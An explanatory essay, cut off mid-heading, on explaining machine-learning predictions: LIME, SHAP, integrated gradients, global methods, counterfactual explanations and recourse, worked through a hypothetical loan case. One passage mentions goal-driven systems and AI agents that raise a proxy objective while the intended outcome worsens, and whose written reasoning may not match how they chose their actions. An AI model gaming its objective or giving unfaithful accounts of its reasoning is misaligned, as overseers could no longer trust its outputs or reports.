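# Explaining machine learning predictions, and the unintended effects of goal-driven systems in use

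## Predictions, explanations and goals

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is research on methods that help people understand why a computer system produced a particular output. Most of the work concerns machine learning, the practice of fitting a mathematical function to data instead of writing the rules by hand. Banks use such functions to decide on loans, courts use them to estimate who will reoffend, and websites use them to choose what a visitor sees. Often nobody, including the people who built the function, can follow how it gets from its inputs to its output. A second problem is that developers set these systems to raise or lower some measured quantity, such as clicks or prediction error, and a system can do well on that quantity while causing effects the organisation never intended. An organisation has to deal with both problems to act safely on the outputs.

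### How a prediction becomes a decision

In machine learning, a model is a function that takes facts about a case, called features, and returns a prediction or some other output. For a loan applicant, the features might include income and debt. The target is the recorded outcome that developers train the model to predict, here whether the applicant repaid. Training starts from past cases for which the developers have both features and outcomes, and a learning algorithm searches for the function whose outputs are closest to the recorded outcomes. The textbook chapter *Classification* gives least squares as a simple example. The algorithm picks the function r that minimizes the sum of (r(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² over all past cases, where xᵢ is the features of case i and yᵢ is its outcome (1 if the borrower repaid, 0 if not). With unlimited data, the best r would amount to a lookup table giving, for every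 combination of features, the share of people with those features who repaid. But the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of features, so most never appear in any lender's records, and the algorithm has to approximate.

Someone still has to choose a cut-off that turns the prediction into an action. If refusing a good borrower and accepting a bad one cost the lender the same, the cut-off that minimises errors is a repayment probability of one half, but the costs are rarely the same. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a tutorial for the scikit-learn software library, uses German credit records and assumes that accepting a bad borrower costs five times as much as refusing a good one. If p is the probability that an applicant repays, the expected cost of approving is 5(1 − p) and that of refusing is p, so the lender should approve only when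 p exceeds 5/6, or about 83 per cent. It would refuse an applicant who is 75 per cent likely to repay, as much because of its own costs as because of anything about the applicant.

Real systems usually have more layers than this. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the model from the AI system around it, which may combine several models with business rules, guard rails and blacklists. If a blacklist triggered the refusal, describing the model's calculations will not explain it.

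A hypothetical lender uses a model that scores applicants on income and debt, where a higher score means a better prospect of repayment. The average applicant scores 50, and the lender approves anyone who scores at least 30. It refuses an applicant who scores 25. When she asks for reasons, the lender could explain what put her 25 points below the average, or what would have gained her the 5 points she needed for approval. These are different explanations, and either could be a correct answer.

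### Why people cannot read some models

If the lender's model were a formula that adds points for income and subtracts points for debt, anyone could check the 25 by hand. But a formula can have too many terms to check this way. In *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, Martens and Provost studied models that classify web pages by the words on them, using tens of thousands to millions of features. Even when such a model only adds up a weight for each word, the full list of weights gives little insight into why it flagged a particular page.

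Interactions between features make a model even harder to understand. In a neural network or a large collection of decision trees, the effect of one feature can depend on the values of others, so the same extra debt might lower a low earner's score by ten points and leave a high earner's unchanged. A model with 100 features has 4,950 pairs that could interact in this way and 161,700 triples. The developers can print out every number in the model, but no one can hold enough of the calculation in mind to understand it, so people call such a model opaque, or a black box.

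A readable model (the literature usually says "interpretable") is one whose full decision rule a person can inspect directly. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) offers a strict test of readability, which is that a person should be able to take the inputs and the model's parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. Whether a model passes depends heavily on its size, so no family of models is readable by nature, as Lipton points out. A deep decision tree or a very long list of rules may be harder to follow than a compact neural network. The textbook chapter *Explainability* describes a clearly readable model, a scorecard that a judge could work out on paper to predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. It awards points for five factors built from three features: age at release, number of prior arrests, and whether any of those arrests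 was for a misdemeanour.

### Explaining a prediction after the fact

Opaque models are usually given a post-hoc explanation, an account of the output that a separate method produces after training. Many of these methods need only the model's inputs and outputs, which *Tensions Between the Proxies of Human Values in AI* (2022) gives as a reason for their popularity. A typical method changes the inputs and records how the output changes. The result describes how the model behaved, which *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) distinguishes from knowledge of how the model works internally. Martens and colleagues see some irony in addressing the complexity of one algorithm by adding another.

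An explanation is local if it covers a single prediction, such as this applicant's 25, and global if it covers the model's behaviour as a whole. Which kind is useful depends on who is asking. Martens and Provost note that in many uses of credit scoring, regulation requires every decision to be justifiable, often before the lender puts the system into use. That calls for a global explanation, and the industry mostly responded by keeping to linear models with a few well-understood variables. The refused applicant has little use for a description of the whole model, because she wants to know about her own 25.

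Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model does. If the lender told the applicant that her unstable employment counted against her, the explanation would be unfaithful, because the model has no feature for employment. *Tensions Between the Proxies of Human Values in AI* reports a broader objection, that an explanation can never be completely faithful to a black box without being equal to it. This is hard to dispute for complete explanations of a whole model, but it has less force against a modest claim about a single prediction. The statement "With this much less debt you would have scored 31" leaves out nearly everything about the model, but it may be exactly true, and anyone can check it by running the model again. It is unclear how often the explanations people receive are true in this way, and whether the recipients take them to mean more than they do.

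An applicant who asks why she was refused credit may want to know how the model and its cut-off led to the refusal, or what in her finances and her future makes her a bad risk. Martens and colleagues observe that even data scientists with experience in causal inference have trouble keeping the causes inside a system apart from the causes in the world. A model can predict well from features that accompany the outcome without causing it. Lipton gives an example from consumer credit, where borrowers can improve their debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits and spending exactly as before. "Your debt ratio was too high" could therefore be a faithful answer to the applicant's question about the system, and acting on it could get her the loan without changing her ability to repay it.

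### What people want explanations for

The demand for explanations is older than modern machine learning. MYCIN, a program that Stanford researchers built in the 1970s, advised doctors on infections by applying several hundred hand-written rules. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a session in which the program prompts the doctor to enter whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY, and the program prints the rule it is applying: the organism is already known to be gram-negative and rod-shaped, among other things, and if the patient did not catch it in hospital, there is strongly suggestive evidence, rated 0.8, that it belongs to a certain family of bacteria. Typing WHY again brings up the next step in the chain. The doctor can also type HOW with a line number to see the grounds for that line, which for the gram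 stain are that the doctor had entered it earlier.

MYCIN's explanation feature began as a debugging aid. According to the project's own retrospective, *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, Edward Shortliffe added a command that displayed the current rule in program code, and the group then saw that an English version would give physicians a partial justification for the question on the screen. Almost ten years later, a survey of 200 physicians found that they ranked good explanations as the most important requirement for such a program. The survey did not measure whether explanations improved their decisions. MYCIN had one large advantage over its successors, which was that people had written its rules, so it could print the rule it had applied. A trained neural network contains no such rules to print. But MYCIN could not explain why a rule was medically sound, because it held no knowledge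 of the underlying mechanisms.

Martens and colleagues list five main purposes for explanations today. They discuss the interested parties separately and do not assign each purpose to one group, but their account and the older literature suggest which groups care most about each purpose.

1. Acceptance of the system. This matters above all to managers. Operations managers have to sign off on a model before it goes into use, and Martens and Provost report that they would rather understand it than take the technical team's word.
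2. Justification of single decisions. The people affected want this, and so do the employees who have to answer their complaints.
3. Detection of faulty reasoning in a case, in time to correct it. Users such as loan officers and judges need this when they decide whether to override an output.
4. Improvement of the model and its training data. This is the developers' concern, and *Explainability* cites a 2020 study in which debugging was by far the most common use of explanation tools.
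5. Long-term learning, about the business and the world as well as the model. Anyone may benefit. Martens and Provost found that the word "welcome" counted towards classifying a page as adult content, which looked like an error until they recalled that adult sites often greet visitors with a request to confirm their age.

Regulators and auditors want evidence that a system complies with the law, which may require both justifications of individual decisions and formal documentation of the whole system. An explanation detailed enough for them, or for a developer, may be useless to an applicant.

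These purposes also differ in whether they require the explanation to be faithful, a difference that gets too little attention. A developer who debugs a model from a false account of it will fix the wrong thing. But a merely plausible account may be enough to persuade a manager to adopt a system or to satisfy a customer. The MYCIN group openly listed persuasion among its reasons for wanting explanations. This was fairly harmless because the program printed its actual rules, but a post-hoc method that persuades without being faithful can do harm.

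### Objectives and intentions

Lipton suggests that people ask for explanations when a model's formal objective does not match the costs in real use. An objective is the measured quantity that developers train or set a system to raise or lower. If a model's test score captured everything its users cared about, the score would be enough. The loan model's objective is prediction error, but the lender also wants to make money and stay within the law. Lipton's own example is hiring, where an employer wants productive staff and an ethical and legal process, but typically cannot optimise ethics or legality directly.

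A goal-driven system selects its outputs or actions by how well they score on an objective. A simple example is an algorithm that fills a social media feed with the posts most likely to attract clicks. A more complex one is an AI agent, a language model that carries out a task over many steps by using software tools. The review *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (2020) uses "goal-driven" more narrowly, for research on agents and robots that can justify their behaviour to lay users. The wider sense also covers feeds. In both feeds and agents, the objective is usually a proxy, a measured quantity used in place of what the organisation wants, and a system can increase the proxy while the outcome the organisation wants gets worse. A faithful explanation of one output does not settle whether this is happening. For example, "This post came first because the algorithm predicted it would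 get many clicks" may be correct without showing whether clicks were the right objective.

If people demand explanations because a system's objective differs from what was intended, explanation is only one possible remedy, and people who work on these systems disagree about which to rely on. Some keep the opaque model for its predictive power and explain its outputs afterwards. Others start with the people affected, and hold that an organisation owes them reasons they can understand and contest. Advocates of readable models reply that if a simple model can imitate the opaque one closely enough to explain it, the organisation should ask why it is not using the simple model. Those who rely on testing care about measured results, and can cite Lipton's point that if trust means confidence in a model's performance, a sufficiently accurate model can be trusted without any explanation. Still others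 put the objective first, arguing that neither reading a model nor testing it against its target will help much if the target is wrong.

Much of this disagreement depends on four questions that evidence can at least partly answer. The first is whether explanations accurately describe what the model does. If they often don't, explaining opaque models after the fact loses most of its appeal, and the people affected may be given reasons that played no part in the decision. The second is whether people make better decisions when they see explanations or only feel more confident. The third is whether, in cases where a system pursued the wrong goal, an explanation would have revealed it. The fourth is whether anyone can explain the behaviour of AI agents, which take many actions in a row and produce a written account of their reasoning that may not match how they chose those actions.

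## The case for explaining opaque models after the fact

Organisations mostly keep opaque models because they predict better than simple ones or take less work to build. *Explainability* gives both reasons, and adds that a model small enough to read can hold only a limited number of rules, so its developers must put more effort into preparing the features. For a lender, lower accuracy means more bad loans and more refusals of people who would have repaid. Advocates of post-hoc explanation want to keep the most accurate model to avoid these losses, and use explanations to catch its errors before it goes into use and in individual cases afterwards.

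In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) argue that accuracy on test data is a poor basis for trust, because test data usually shares the defects of the training data. They cite a medical dataset in which patients' ID numbers correlated strongly with the outcome. A model could score well on such data by using the ID number, and nobody would notice from the predictions alone. A list of the features behind a few predictions would include the ID number, and a doctor would see that something was wrong. They also wanted a method that works on any model, so that developers can compare candidates with one tool and keep using it when they replace the model.

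Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, answer the objection that such explanations only approximate the model. They point out that people rely on human experts' explanations, even though these often don't match how the experts reached their judgements either. This is a weak defence, since people may be wrong to rely on them. The paper's better argument is that a simplified explanation may be enough for a doctor to predict how the output would change with the inputs, and a doctor who can do that knows enough to decide how much weight to give it. Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, makes a similar case for science, where researchers routinely learn from simplifications they know are false in detail. But Oh requires researchers to test each explanation against evidence, which a refused loan applicant can't do, and restricts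 the argument to models that researchers can open and probe.

### LIME: a simple model around one case

A function too complicated to describe as a whole may still be close to a straight line near one case, just as a short piece of a curve is nearly straight. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), the method Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, finds that line in five steps.

1. Describe the case as a list of parts that a person can recognise, each of which can be on or off. For a text these are words. For a photograph they are super-pixels, patches of neighbouring pixels that look alike.
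2. Perturb the case. The program makes thousands of altered copies by switching off parts at random, which means deleting words or greying out patches.
3. Query the model, recording its output for every copy.
4. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original, so that copies with few changes count most.
5. Fit a simple model to the weighted results, usually a sum with one weight for each part and a limit on how many parts it may use.

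The weights in that sum are a feature attribution, a score for each feature that represents how much it contributed to one prediction. In symbols, the explanation of case x is

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ], with L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))².

Here f is the opaque model and g is a candidate from a family G of simple models. Each z is an altered copy of x, and z′ lists which of its parts are on and off. The closeness weight is πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is a distance and σ sets how fast the weight falls as copies get further from x. L is the weighted squared error of the simple model, and Ω(g) measures its complexity. In their experiments, Ribeiro and colleagues capped explanations at K parts by setting Ω to zero for those within the limit and to infinity for longer ones.

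For the hypothetical applicant who scored 25, the lender can switch off income, debt or both by substituting the average applicant's values, which gives four versions of her case. The score is 50 with both features off, 40 with only income on, 45 with only debt on, and 25 with both on. If her actual case gets a weight of 1, the two versions with one feature off get ½, and the version with both off gets ¼, the best-fitting sum gives income −16.7 and debt −11.7 and puts her score at 26.1. With equal weights, it gives −15 and −10 and puts her score at 27.5. Income is the larger factor either way, but the sizes depend on σ, which someone has to choose, and neither sum gives her actual score of 25.

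The misfit arises because income and debt interact. Separately they lose her 10 and 5 points, but together they lose her 25, and a plain sum has no term for the extra 10. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the case, there may be no faithful linear explanation, and they suggest measuring the fit and showing it to the user. The choice of parts can also hide the reason for a prediction. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", switching patches on and off won't reveal why, because the tone belongs to the whole picture.

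### Catching a bad model

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether people could use these explanations to spot a model that should not go into use. One of their models sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and got 94 per cent of the held-out posts right. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". The word "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training posts, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class. This is a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the target in the training data but fails to hold where the model is used. On a fresh set of web pages about the two subjects, the model got only 57.3 per cent right. A second version, trained with many of the misleading words removed, got 69.0 per cent of the web pages right but only 88.6 per cent of the newsgroup posts, so a developer who went by test accuracy would have chosen the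 model that did worse on the web pages.

Most of the online workers who compared explanations from both versions picked the better version. In a follow-up, workers with no training in machine learning removed words they thought irrelevant. After three rounds, which took just under 11 minutes in total, the retrained models did much better on the web pages. I can't think of a repair that takes less effort, and this is the strongest practical result in the paper.

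The paper's best-known experiment used photographs of huskies and wolves. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 images, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other images, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. The researchers then showed ten predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight predictions were correct, and the two errors were a wolf without snow and a husky with snow. Before seeing any explanations, the students said whether they trusted the model, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same images with LIME's explanations, which showed only patches of snow for the misclassified husky, and answered again.

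| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the bad model | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

A majority of three independent evaluators decided whether each answer mentioned the snow. The result is good evidence that an explanation can expose a flaw of this kind. But no comparison group looked at the images again without explanations, so the second look may account for part of the change. The flaw also occupied a visible region of the picture, and the students had learned about such flaws in their course. The result does not show whether explanations help people make better decisions at work.

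### SHAP: dividing up the difference

Since LIME's attributions depend on a more or less arbitrary choice of weights, it would help to have a principled way to choose them. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took one from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley had worked out how to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the players, given what every possible subgroup would have earned without the others. In SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), the players are features. What they divide is the difference between the prediction and a baseline, the reference case or average from which the attribution starts. Feature i receives

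φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ F∖{i} of [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where F is the set of all features and v(S) is the expected output given only the features in S. The second bracket is the change from adding feature i to S. The first is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. The formula therefore reveals the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each one adds.

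The applicant's income and debt can be revealed in two orders. If income comes first, the score falls from 50 to 40, and debt then lowers it to 25, so income accounts for 10 points and debt for 15. If debt comes first, the score falls to 45, and income then lowers it to 25, so debt accounts for 5 points and income for 20. On average, income lowers the score by 15 points and debt lowers it by 10, which adds up to the 25-point shortfall.

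These Shapley values do not predict what would happen if one feature changed. Income has a value of −15, but an average income would have raised her score by 20 points, to 45, if her debt had stayed the same. An average debt alone would have raised it by 15, although debt has a value of −10. The values differ from these changes because they split the 10 points of interaction evenly between the two features, which is a reasonable way to divide credit.

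Lundberg and Lee's main argument for Shapley values is a uniqueness theorem. They consider explanations that add up one number per feature, and set three requirements:

- Local accuracy: the baseline and the attributions add up to the model's actual output.
- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the case gets zero.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that a feature's contribution rises or stays the same whatever the other features are, its attribution does not fall.

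Only Shapley values meet all three. LIME's explanations have the same additive form, so with its usual weights it must violate local accuracy or consistency, as it did for the applicant. Lundberg and Lee derived the weights that make LIME's regression return Shapley values, and called the result Kernel SHAP. These weights are infinite for the copy with everything on and the copy with everything off, so the sum must equal exactly 25 and 50 for those copies. The two copies in between each have an error of 5 points, and the attributions are −15 and −10.

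However, the theorem does not define v(S). To score the applicant on income alone, the lender has to average over the debts of either all applicants or only those with incomes like hers. If people on her income tend to owe more than average, the second approach might give 36 instead of 40. With the other scores unchanged, income would then get −17 and debt −8. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that the two approaches agree only when the features are independent of each other. Averaging over all applicants can feed the model combinations of features that rarely occur. Averaging over similar applicants can give credit to a feature the model never uses, if it carries information about one the model does use. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP by the second approach, but several of their approximations assume independence and so amount to the first.

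They also compared the methods with how people assign credit. In one story, three men together earned $1 for each question their best scorer got right. They scored 5, 4 and 0, so they earned $5, which Shapley values divide into $3, $2 and nothing. Participants' answers in this test and a similar one agreed much more closely with SHAP than with the other methods. This supports Shapley values as an intuitive way to share credit when people understand the whole function, but users of an opaque model don't have that understanding.

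### Integrated gradients and heat maps

In image models the features are pixels. Even a 100-by-100 picture has 10,000 of them, far too many to try in every combination. Methods for neural networks mostly use gradients instead. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one input changes slightly. Training a network already requires gradients, so software can compute them quickly. The simplest heat map, a saliency map, colours each pixel by the size of its gradient.

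A gradient can mislead because it describes only how the output responds to very small changes in the input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit, although x is the only reason the output is 1 rather than 0. The same happens when a network's confidence in its answer is so high that small changes to the input make no difference.

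Their method, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline input x′ and moves in a straight line to the actual input x, adding up the gradients along the way:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

F is the network's output, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example above, the line crosses the stretch where the function rises, so x gets the full credit of 1. The attributions always sum to F(x) − F(x′), a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. In practice, a program replaces the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps, and developers can check the approximation by comparing the attributions' total with F(x) − F(x′).

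The baseline determines what the heat map explains. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an input that contains no signal and gives an output close to zero, such as an all-black image. But the formula multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so with a black baseline, any black pixel in the photograph gets exactly zero, even if the network recognised the object by its black parts. Other common baselines are a blurred copy, an average over the data, or a sample of real cases, and each can produce a different map. In the loan example, the refused applicant's attributions have to sum to −25 if the baseline is the average applicant, but to −5 if it is someone who just reached the cut-off of 30.

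The straight-line path from the baseline to the input is also a choice. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller value all along the line. The Shapley method gives half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one answer over the other. They also claimed that integrated gradients is the only method of its type with certain desirable properties. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that later work found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and they prove uniqueness under other sets of conditions. Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, show a practical problem with the path. They moved a bump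 in a simple two-input function around a circle, always far from the point they were explaining, and the attribution at that point changed substantially when the bump crossed the line from the baseline.

SmoothGrad and occlusion are two other common heat-map methods. SmoothGrad averages saliency maps over many noisy copies of the image, which reduces speckle. Occlusion covers one patch of the image at a time and records the change in the model's output. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) uses 64 noisy copies for SmoothGrad and 12-by-12-pixel patches for occlusion, shifted 8 pixels at a time. The researchers chose the settings by looking at example maps, so the settings partly reflect what looked sensible to them.

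Sundararajan and colleagues report cases in which attributions helped them understand or debug a network. For a network that grades diabetic eye disease, the attributions clustered on visible lesions in the image. In a chemistry network, several atoms received identical attributions although they were bonded to different neighbours, and the researchers traced this suspicious result to a flaw in the network's design. In a model that classifies questions by the type of answer they need, the name "charles" counted towards "yes or no". In the last two cases, the attributions led developers to a specific problem, as advocates hope they will.

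### Methods for the whole model

A developer or regulator may need to know what a model relies on in general. To measure this with permutation importance, a developer records the model's accuracy on labelled test data, shuffles one feature's values among the cases to remove the information it carried, and measures accuracy again. If shuffling incomes lowers a loan model's accuracy from 85 to 70 per cent, and shuffling debts lowers it from 85 to 82 per cent, the model relies more on income than on debt. *Explainability* applies the same idea to a model that predicts reoffending, where shuffling sex might barely affect accuracy and shuffling the number of prior arrests might affect it a lot. If two features carry much the same information, the model may rely partly on each, and then each can look unimportant when shuffled separately.

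Permutation importance measures the size of a feature's effect but not its direction or shape, which a partial dependence plot shows. To make one, the developer sets one feature, such as debt, to the same value for every case in the test data, leaves the other features unchanged, averages the predictions, and repeats this for a range of values. Plotting the averages shows whether predictions fall steadily as debt rises, drop suddenly at some point, or hardly change.

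But averaging can hide interactions. If extra debt lowers only low earners' scores by ten points, and half the applicants are low earners, the plot shows a five-point drop, even though no applicant's score falls by five points. Plotting a separate line for each case, known as individual conditional expectation, would reveal the two groups. Ribeiro and colleagues offer another way to explain the whole model using single cases. Their program picks a small set of cases whose explanations together cover the most important features, so that a person with time to read only ten explanations avoids repetition.

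### Choosing a method

These methods answer different questions, and some apparent disagreements between them come from that.

| Method | Question it answers | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Which parts of this case matter most to the output when some are removed? | Thousands of model runs per case |
| SHAP | How does the gap between this output and the average divide among the features? | Exact calculation doubles with each added feature; approximations are much cheaper |
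| Integrated gradients | Which inputs account for the change in output between the baseline and this case? | 20 to 300 gradient calculations per case, with access to the model's internals |
| Occlusion | How much does the output change when this patch is covered? | One model run per patch |
| Permutation importance | How much accuracy does the model lose without this feature's information? | One pass over labelled data per feature and shuffle |
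| Partial dependence | How does the average output vary with this feature? | One pass over the data per value plotted |

Running times depend heavily on the model. An exact Shapley calculation with 20 features needs over a million combinations, but a version called TreeSHAP avoids this by using the structure of decision trees. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes LIME as slower than such specialised versions, and found it less stable than SHAP in its tests. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) runs LIME with 5,000 altered copies per case, a typical setting. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues took under 3 seconds to explain one prediction from a random forest of 1,000 decision trees with that many copies. Explaining an image prediction from a large neural network took about 10 minutes.

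Speed is easier to compare than quality, because nobody knows the correct attribution for a real loan decision. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, therefore generated three synthetic datasets, each with 5,000 cases and 20 features, from formulas that used only five or six of the features, so that he could calculate how much each feature should count in every case. He trained a neural network on each dataset and compared five methods, including his own new method, AGOP-IxG, which filters a case's gradient to keep the directions that matter across the training data. The table gives the average rank correlation between each method's attributions and the calculated answers, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

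| Method | Linear data | Sparse non-linear data | Data with interactions | Seconds per dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.53 | under 0.1 |
| SHAP | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 33 |
| LIME | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 15 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 2 |
| Gradient times input | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.01 |

Among the established methods, LIME did best when the data followed a linear formula and worst when it did not, as expected, since it fits straight lines. SHAP did best on the other two datasets. Here SHAP was slower than LIME, though it was faster for decision trees. Katakam estimates that explaining a million decisions a day with SHAP would take about nine hours of processor time.

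Katakam's scoring is a problem because it takes the correct answers from the formulas that generated the data, not from the networks he trained. On the two non-linear sets, the networks fitted their training data perfectly, including the random errors, but classified only about 85 per cent of new cases correctly, so they may have used some of the irrelevant features. If they did, an attribution that gave those features weight would be faithful to the network but lose marks, while a method that filtered them out would gain marks. Katakam scores only the cases that the network classified correctly, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

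His second test used real data on incomes and credit card defaults. For each method, he averaged the attributions into one ranking of features, replaced the top features with their average values, retrained the network and measured how far accuracy fell. The five methods differed by less than 0.01 on a summary measure of about 0.4, and none was consistently best. His own method came last on the income data. The small differences are reassuring for a developer who only wants to know which features matter overall, but they don't help a lender decide how to explain one refusal. All of these results also come from a single type of neural network, while many loan models are collections of decision trees.

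For images, which method scores best can depend on the measure. Murphy and Shrestha compared methods on 1,000 photographs by restoring or blurring the highest-ranked pixels first and tracking the network's output. When they ranked pixels by the size of their attributions, ignoring sign, SmoothGrad scored 0.165 and integrated gradients 0.080. When they counted only pixels with positive attributions, SmoothGrad scored 0.020 and integrated gradients 0.076. They too were introducing their own method, which came first or second on every measure.

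Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Sarpong and Commey cite this result and argue that it usually makes no sense to call either explanation the correct one, because each rests on different assumptions about the baseline, the path or what it means for a feature to be absent. They want researchers to report those assumptions with every attribution. I would go further for decisions about people. A lender should fix the method and the baseline before it sees any results, since otherwise it could choose whichever explanation is most convenient.

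## The case for giving reasons to the people affected

LIME and SHAP mostly serve the people who build a model or act on its outputs. The argument for also giving reasons to the people affected is that a lender, employer or benefits office owes anyone it turns down an explanation they can understand and contest, however accurate its model is. A lender that gets 95 per cent of its decisions right still gets one in twenty wrong. The applicant may be the only person who can spot the mistake, because she knows whether the debt on file is hers. Even if the refusal is correct, she needs to know what caused it so that she can plan sensibly.

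*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) traces the demand for reasons to two ideas about autonomy. The practical idea is that people need information to get a better result next time. The moral idea is that people deserve to know what counted against them, even if they can do nothing about it. An explanation can meet one of these demands without meeting the other, which causes many of the problems with the methods and laws below.

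### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation states how the inputs would have had to differ for the output to change. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of a loan applicant who was refused with an income of £30,000 but would have been accepted with £45,000. They argue that such an explanation can help people understand a decision, contest it, and learn what to change, without describing the inside of the model, which few applicants could follow and few companies want to publish.

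A program finds the statement by searching for the closest case that gets the desired output:

arg min over x′, max over λ, of [ λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′) ].

Here x is the actual case, x′ is the altered case, f is the model and y′ is the output the person wanted. The first term penalises an altered case whose output differs from y′, and d measures how far the altered case is from the actual one. The weight λ sets the balance between them. The program solves for x′, then raises λ and solves again until the output is close enough to y′. This resembles training, except that the model stays fixed and the program adjusts the case.

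The hypothetical applicant scored 25 and needed 30. Suppose that, near her case, each extra 100 euros of monthly income adds one point, and so does each 1,000 euros less debt. Then 500 euros more income would get her the loan, and so would 5,000 euros less debt, or a mixture of the two. The distance measure d decides which of these she hears about. Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ,

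where MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k: half of all cases lie within that distance of the median. Dividing by it makes a change count for less if the feature varies a lot between people. If the figure is 800 euros for income and 6,000 euros for debt, the income change has a distance of 0.63 and the debt change 0.83, so the lender reports income. At a second lender with the same model but customers whose incomes vary half as much, the income change has a distance of 1.25, and the same applicant hears about her debt.

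The closest case depends on the form of the measure as well as the scale. If the first lender squared the scaled differences before adding them, the closest case would combine 320 euros more income with 1,800 euros less debt. Wachter and colleagues prefer the unsquared version because its closest case tends to differ in only a few features, which makes the result easier to communicate.

Wachter and colleagues tried several measures of distance on a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam score. For each student, they computed a counterfactual, a set of changes that would have led to an average prediction. With squared distances in raw units, the counterfactual for a student with a grade average of 2.7 raised it to 8.4, because a few grade points counted as a small change compared with the exam scores. With the recommended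 measure, her grades stayed the same and her exam score rose instead. For both black students in the five examples, the counterfactual changed their race to white, which is evidence that the prediction depended on race. But as the paper points out, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant, because it describes only some of the facts the decision depended on.

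### Recourse

Telling a refused applicant that she would have got the loan if she were younger is no help to her. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, therefore study recourse, a person's ability to change a model's decision by altering inputs that she can actually alter. Their search is

minimise cost(a; x) subject to f(x + a) = +1 and a ∈ A(x),

where a is a set of changes, +1 stands for approval, and A(x) contains only the changes open to this person. She can gain a degree but not lose one, and she cannot change her age. For linear models, which add up a weight for each feature, the program either finds the cheapest change or proves that none exists. The proof is valuable because when an ordinary explanation method finds no workable change, there may still be one. By running the program on many cases, a lender can learn before launch how many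 applicants its model would shut out for good.

Ustun and colleagues measure the cost of recourse in percentiles. A cost of 0.25 means the person must move at least one feature by 25 percentiles within the population. In their first experiment, on credit card records of 30,000 people, they varied a routine training setting that controls how many features a model uses. Test error barely changed, but the median cost of recourse rose from 0.20 to 0.39, and some people lost recourse altogether. They traced the loss to a feature recording whether someone had ever defaulted, since people cannot undo a past default. They suggest replacing it with a feature that records recent defaults.

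Their second experiment imitated a lender with few young customers. They trained one model on 112,500 people and another on the same data without anyone under 35, and set both to approve one person in ten. For young adults, the median cost of recourse was 0.14 under the full model and 0.66 under the model trained without them. A developer looking only at overall accuracy could easily miss such a difference.

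However, a change that would win approval need not be good advice. One of the lists of changes that Ustun and colleagues print, for a 28-year-old, includes increasing the number of times she has been 60 to 89 days late with a payment from zero to one. The list correctly describes what their model would reward, but no sensible lender would want to send it. Their measure of difficulty also assumes, unless an expert adjusts it, that moving one percentile is equally hard for every feature.

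### From a feature to an action

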